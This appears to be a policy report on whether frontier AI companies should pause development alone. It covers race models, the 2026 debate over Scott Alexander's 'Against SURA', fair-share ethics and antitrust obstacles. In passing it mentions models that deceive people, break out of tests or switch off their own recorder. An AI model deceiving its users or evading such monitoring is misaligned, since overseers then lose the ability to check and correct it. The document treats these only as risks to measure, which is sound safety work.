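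The models differ more on who creates the danger. In Gan's model, when the three companies move at equal speeds, each contributes a third of it, so any of them can lower the total by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader creates danger. If the head of safety's company is in second place, a pause would lower the danger in Gan's model but have no effect on it at first in Fudenberg and Koh's. It could do harm there, because a leader is less willing to wait for a follower that will take longer to catch up.

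The models' predictions also depend heavily on the prize. In Tan's model the winner takes nearly everything, while in Gan's it takes half. If a head start had no effect on who wins, the companies in Gan's model would cut their research to 0.33 percent without any agreement, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 12 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, only profits that rise and fall as the companies advance, so a leader that lets its rival catch up still has a good business.

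Information about rivals has opposite effects in different models. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's skill, because teams that know they are close take more risks. But those teams choose their safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, so each can reward restraint it sees in the other. Revealing that a company has slowed down therefore helps, but revealing how close the race is may do harm.

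Adding companies usually makes the race worse. In Gan's model, two racing companies put 11 percent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model involves only two companies. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to larger groups only if every company sees every stop immediately.

Gan's model is probably the closest to reality for a quiet pause by one of several frontier developers. But no company in it can slow down in response to another and then speed up again if others don't follow, so the model leaves out the main hope behind a conditional pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better when one company is clearly ahead and its rivals can check that it has slowed down.

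### What data could settle

Researchers could test some of these assumptions. Gan's value for κ implies that a six-week delay lowers a company's odds against each rival by about 10 percent. In an even race among three companies, that reduces its chance of winning from 33 to 31 percent. Sales figures from the months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, or after Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, could show whether customers respond that strongly to a short delay. The companies also know what share of their computing power goes to research and could let outside evaluators publish it.

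The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on whether only the leader is dangerous. They involved agents from several companies, which fits Gan's assumption better than Fudenberg and Koh's, although none was close to the kind of disaster in either model.

Evaluators inside the companies could also measure how long new models stay secret and whether rivals shift computing power away from research after one company pauses. OpenAI's two-week halt is a weak test because Gan's model predicts almost no response to such a small slowdown.

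The safety gained from a month of delay is harder to measure. Researchers can test whether models of similar ability deceive people or break out of tests less often after more months of safety work, but they can't assume that the risk of a catastrophe falls at the same rate. No one can measure the yearly risk of a catastrophe either, and most of the advice depends on it. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader should race if the yearly risk is 2 percent, slow at 5 percent if its rival has a reasonable chance of slowing too, and slow at 12 percent even if the rival never will.

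## The dispute over pausing alone, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that advanced AI might kill everyone debated whether one company should stop building it while others carried on. The essayist Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* (October 31, 2026) that a careful company that stops alone wastes time it could later spend on safety. Several people who share many of his fears published replies over the next five weeks.

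### Saving the lead for later

Alexander uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that stopping is the only ethical course, even without a plan for what happens if the race continues. On this view, a company that takes seriously the problem of getting AI to do what people intend (alignment) must stop even if it expects its rivals to keep going. It also holds that worried employees, including those who work on safety, should quit, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own.

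Alexander compares this with two broader plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades and give researchers time to solve alignment or find ways to raise human intelligence. Plan C applies if the world fails to agree on a pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as they stay ahead of the nearest company that doesn't. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release what they hope is a safe superintelligence just before that competitor overtakes them.

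He wants them to use the lead as late as possible because they could then study AI that is close to superintelligence and get help from it. If a month of research at that stage is worth three months today, a company that saves a six-month lead gets the equivalent of 18 months. If it uses two of those months to pause now, it gets only 14, two now and 12 later.

Alexander still prefers plan A and calls plan C dangerous, but he doubts that the world will agree to a global pause in time. Some made-up numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving after a global pause, 50 percent if a careful company leads at the end of the race, and 20 percent if a careless one does. If the careful company keeps going, the chance of a global pause is 10 percent, so the overall chance of survival is 54 percent. If it stops for good and no global pause follows, a careless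 company takes the lead. Stopping therefore improves the chance of survival only if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10 percent to at least 49 percent.

If plan C would give humanity only a 25 percent chance, stopping only has to raise the chance of a global pause to 16 percent. The case for waiting also weakens if the careful company might not stop later. If there is only an even chance that it will, and it is otherwise no safer than a careless company, the chance of a global pause has to reach 29 percent. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Stopping alone also wastes less of the lead if another careful company is close behind, because that company can still use most of it.

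Decker (2026) sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize. He argues that careful companies need a lead and some market power to take precautions such as closer monitoring and delays. If they paused now, he says, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Anthropic had given a similar warning in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

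Plan C also depends on good alignment teams, so Alexander objects to telling safety staff to quit. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees take the danger seriously and 200 of them leave, that share falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. The company may be less willing to stop later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that many good outcomes might come through plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop would also help plan C. This is plausible, since a company may find it harder to skip precautions at the end if its staff and customers have heard the warnings. A few more resignations could easily have a different effect from every worried employee leaving.

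### A pause that can end

Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a lone pause, and had admitted as much deep in his essay. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves people to alignment and product work instead of laying them off, and resumes training if others don't follow. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It can adapt the definition later if they join.

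A pause like this avoids much of the loss that worries Alexander. Suppose a failed attempt uses up some of the lead and lowers the chance of survival under plan C from 50 percent to 45 percent. The attempt is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10 percent to 20 percent. A permanent stop would have to raise that chance to 49 percent.

The threat to resume also gives a selfish rival a better reason to join the pause. If the first company will never restart, the rival can keep racing and hold the lead indefinitely, but if the pause lasts two months, the rival can gain at most about two months. It might still prefer that gain to a joint pause, but it gives up less by joining.

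A company could instead promise to pause only after others do, which would require nothing of it until they acted. Irving disputes that this would make the promise easier for companies to agree to. They would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do. For example, a company that had promised to match any rival's pause would have had trouble deciding whether OpenAI's partial two-week halt counted.

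Irving's own proposal requires a similar judgment, since the company has to decide, before it restarts, whether others have also paused. But by then the pause has begun, so uncertainty about rivals can't prevent it. By contrast, if five companies each promise to pause after another company does, none of them ever has to pause.

Each company could get around this by promising to pause on a set date if at least three of the five have made the same promise. No company would then have to go first or risk pausing alone. However, the companies would have made the kind of agreement that antitrust lawyers worry about.

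### An argument that every racer can use

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says the plan is nearly the same as openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race. In both cases, people believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so they hurry to build it before the bad side does.

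Buterin uses a version of the golden rule, which asks whether a way of treating people would make the world better if everybody adopted it. He takes the idea partly from Alexander's earlier essays, which praised "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right. Logical debate is one, because the side that is right can usually offer better evidence. A race for the most powerful AI does not favor the side that is right, since a careless company can win it too. Buterin thinks people on both sides of an ordinary conflict often have equally good reasons to believe they are right.

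His argument is a good reason to distrust a company's opinion of itself. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. The argument is less helpful for choosing what to do instead, because both "pause if the others will" and "stop whatever the others do" pass its test.

In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he favors bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If bargaining fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He gives similar examples about voting for Democrats and staying on Twitter.

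Pace offers analogies in which the supposedly better side creates the same danger. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. Another group arms itself to do so first, intending to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it has disrupted the cartels' plan, should reward the second group or arrest it too.

Most of Alexander's examples leave out the danger from the careful company's own product. Ukraine's army, for instance, doesn't risk destroying Ukraine by winning. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because a responsible country's arsenal can also cause an accidental war. Pace's example assumes a Mexican government that can arrest both groups. If some authority could restrain every AI developer, Alexander would presumably ask it for a global pause. Choosing an analogy therefore assumes an answer to whether anyone can stop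 the other companies, which is one of the questions in dispute.

### What a company owes when others default

Mowshowitz also thinks building something that might kill everyone may be wrong even if a rival would build it anyway. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules and not only by their results), but that racing to superintelligence does seem to break a moral rule. At the least, he thinks anyone who keeps building needs a very good reason.

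Judging a company by results and judging it by the risk it imposes on others can give opposite answers. Suppose a careful company's models have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, but by staying in the lead the company lowers the chance that a careless rival's models will do so from 5 percent to 3 percent. The total risk is about 4 percent if the company stays and 5 percent if it leaves, so a person who counts only results would want it to stay. But the company would be imposing a 1 percent risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. The case for staying also depends on the company's own estimate of how much it restrains its rival, which it has an incentive to exaggerate.

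Philosophers have debated a related question, whether people must do more than their fair share when others don't do theirs. Liam Murphy argued in the 1990s that nobody has to sacrifice more for other people's benefit than they would if everyone did their part. On Murphy's view, if five companies should each pay $10 million toward a shared testing laboratory and three refuse, the other two still owe only $10 million each. David Miller also holds that justice doesn't require them to make up the difference, though he allows that they may have humanitarian reasons to.

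Anja Karnein replied in 2014 that fairness concerns how the companies divide the burden among themselves. The two that paid have a complaint against the three that refused, but none against the people in danger, who still need the laboratory. Zofia Stemplowska has argued that people can have a duty to do more than their fair share when others don't do theirs. This seems the better view when lives are at stake and the extra burden is bearable. Otherwise, if two adults could each save one of two drowning children and one adult walked away, the other would be permitted to save one child and leave the second.

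A company can contribute extra money when a rival refuses to pay, but it can't pause on the rival's behalf. Extending its own pause may not reduce the danger from the others at all. Pausing alone may also cost a company more than its share of a joint pause. If a six-week pause would cost it $100 million when everyone stops, but $300 million when customers can leave for a rival, Murphy's limit would allow it to restart after about two weeks, when its losses would reach $100 million.

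However, Murphy's limit applies to duties to help others, and a developer whose own model is dangerous also has a duty not to harm them. A factory can't justify dumping poison in a river because the factory upstream does the same. If the head of safety has good evidence that her company's model is unsafe, her rivals' silence doesn't entitle the company to release it. The fair-share debate is more relevant to what the company should do beyond making its own model safe, such as paying to test everyone's models.

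### Pausing to persuade China

The AI Futures Project applies the idea of a conditional pause to countries. Lifland, writing for the group, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. The work would resume only if talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

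Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and believes developers can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the United States will need an agreement.

A pause by one American company would be a much weaker signal to China than a national pause. The company's American rivals would continue, so the United States would keep most of its lead and China would have little to respond to. Chinese officials might also suspect that the company had paused for commercial reasons. A national pause would be more persuasive because the whole country would be giving something up, but it would also be harder to reverse if China used the time to catch up.

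### How competition law encourages silence

Any pause that depends on rivals requires some communication with them, which is risky under American antitrust law. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without a detailed inquiry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

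Courts may not count safety as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself could be dangerous. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a possible obstacle to weighing safety against lost competition. Other experts there thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. AI companies could argue that shared safety tests improve competition by giving customers products they can trust. That argument is weaker for an agreement to delay better products.

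The class action that followed Amodei's September essay shows why lawyers might want their clients to say little. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements. They treat the essay as an offer to slow down and the other companies' responses as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

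The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently, even if each knows what the others are doing. But if the companies lost, the court would triple the damages. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $10 worth of improvements, the defendants would owe $300 million, and any one of them could have to pay all of it. A rival's lawyer therefore has a strong reason to discourage a reply that mentions release dates, and little to gain from allowing it.

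Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. As the headline suggests, the administration saw the request as a way to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

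The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can issue advisory opinions, and one of the Chamber's experts suggested that a standard-setting organization could address safety concerns. Even Hanley and Rao, who oppose an exemption, propose a way to structure safety talks.

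A business review letter would solve only part of the problem, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs and subscribers could still sue. A company with a release three weeks away would also need the letter quickly. Another expert, however, warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A narrow letter covering the exchange of test results would reduce this risk more than a general exemption would.

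### Steps short of acting alone

The head of safety can do several things in those three weeks that don't require general agreement. When she writes to the other companies again, she can ask about the test separately from any question about delaying a model. "Has your model switched off its recorder?" is much easier for a lawyer to approve than "Will you hold your model back if we do?" She can also suggest that each company send its result to the same outside evaluator, who could report how many models failed without revealing anyone's release plans.

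A conditional commitment needs more care. If she publicly promised to delay her model provided that her rivals did too, a plaintiff could call this an offer, and US regulators have sometimes treated an unaccepted invitation to collude as unlawful. The company would be safer if it decided on a delay independently, announced it, and tied its end to test results. It could also set a date to review the decision using what was then public about other models. It could then restart without asking anyone for a promise. But the announcement would put less pressure on rivals, because the restart would no longer clearly depend on what they did.

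The company could make a stronger conditional offer by telling the government it would support a rule requiring every developer to pass the test before release. American law generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules, even when the rules would limit competition. If the government then imposed the delay, the companies would be obeying an order instead of making an agreement among themselves. But a new rule would almost certainly take longer than three weeks.

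A private report to officials is quicker. An official could ask all five companies the same question without any of them contacting another, and might get answers that their lawyers would not let them send to a competitor. She should include the test itself, so that officials can judge the evidence without relying on her company's interpretation. Officials may still overreact or fail to act, so the report doesn't settle whether her own model is safe to release, but she could learn from it whether the silence comes from ignorance, disagreement or legal advice.

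### The facts behind the dispute

Much of the dispute depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If it would take many years, as Lifland believes, a six-month lead is nearly useless, and plan C is a poor reason to keep racing. If a few months of work with very advanced AI might be enough, saving the lead could be very valuable. Nobody has tested either view on a superintelligent system, and a company that wants to keep building has a reason to prefer the more hopeful one.

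Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a pause until alignment is solved would be permanent. But people who pause can choose a standard short of certainty, such as a very low failure rate in tests that outsiders design. Plan C has the same difficulty, since a company using up its lead must also decide when its AI is safe enough to release. It would have to make that decision with a competitor about to overtake it.

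People also disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Decker thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because it would still need people to keep its machines running. He also doubts that AI will improve explosively, because each new generation has taken far more computing power to train. Buterin describes others who think a superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If Decker is right, a company that pauses now uses up its lead too early, but if he is wrong, waiting for clearer evidence may leave no time to act on it.

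It is easier to study whether one developer stopping alone makes a global pause more likely. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously help, while by his account Alexander believes that SURA hurts even the chances of plan A. The events of September only weakly support Mowshowitz. Coxon resigned days before Amodei called for a slower pace, but much else happened in the same period. Better evidence would come from asking employees and officials, before they knew the outcome, what had changed their minds.

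Finally, some people fear that a pause would be hard to end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away. Progress would then depend on chips alone, and humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that would benefit them so much. She also thinks regulating AI too little is far more dangerous than regulating it too much.

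The pauses of 2026 suggest that one company can stop for a few weeks without starting a slump. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay. For a short pause by one developer, losing customers to a rival is a more realistic worry than being unable to restart. The pauses are weak evidence of how investors would respond to a global halt lasting years.
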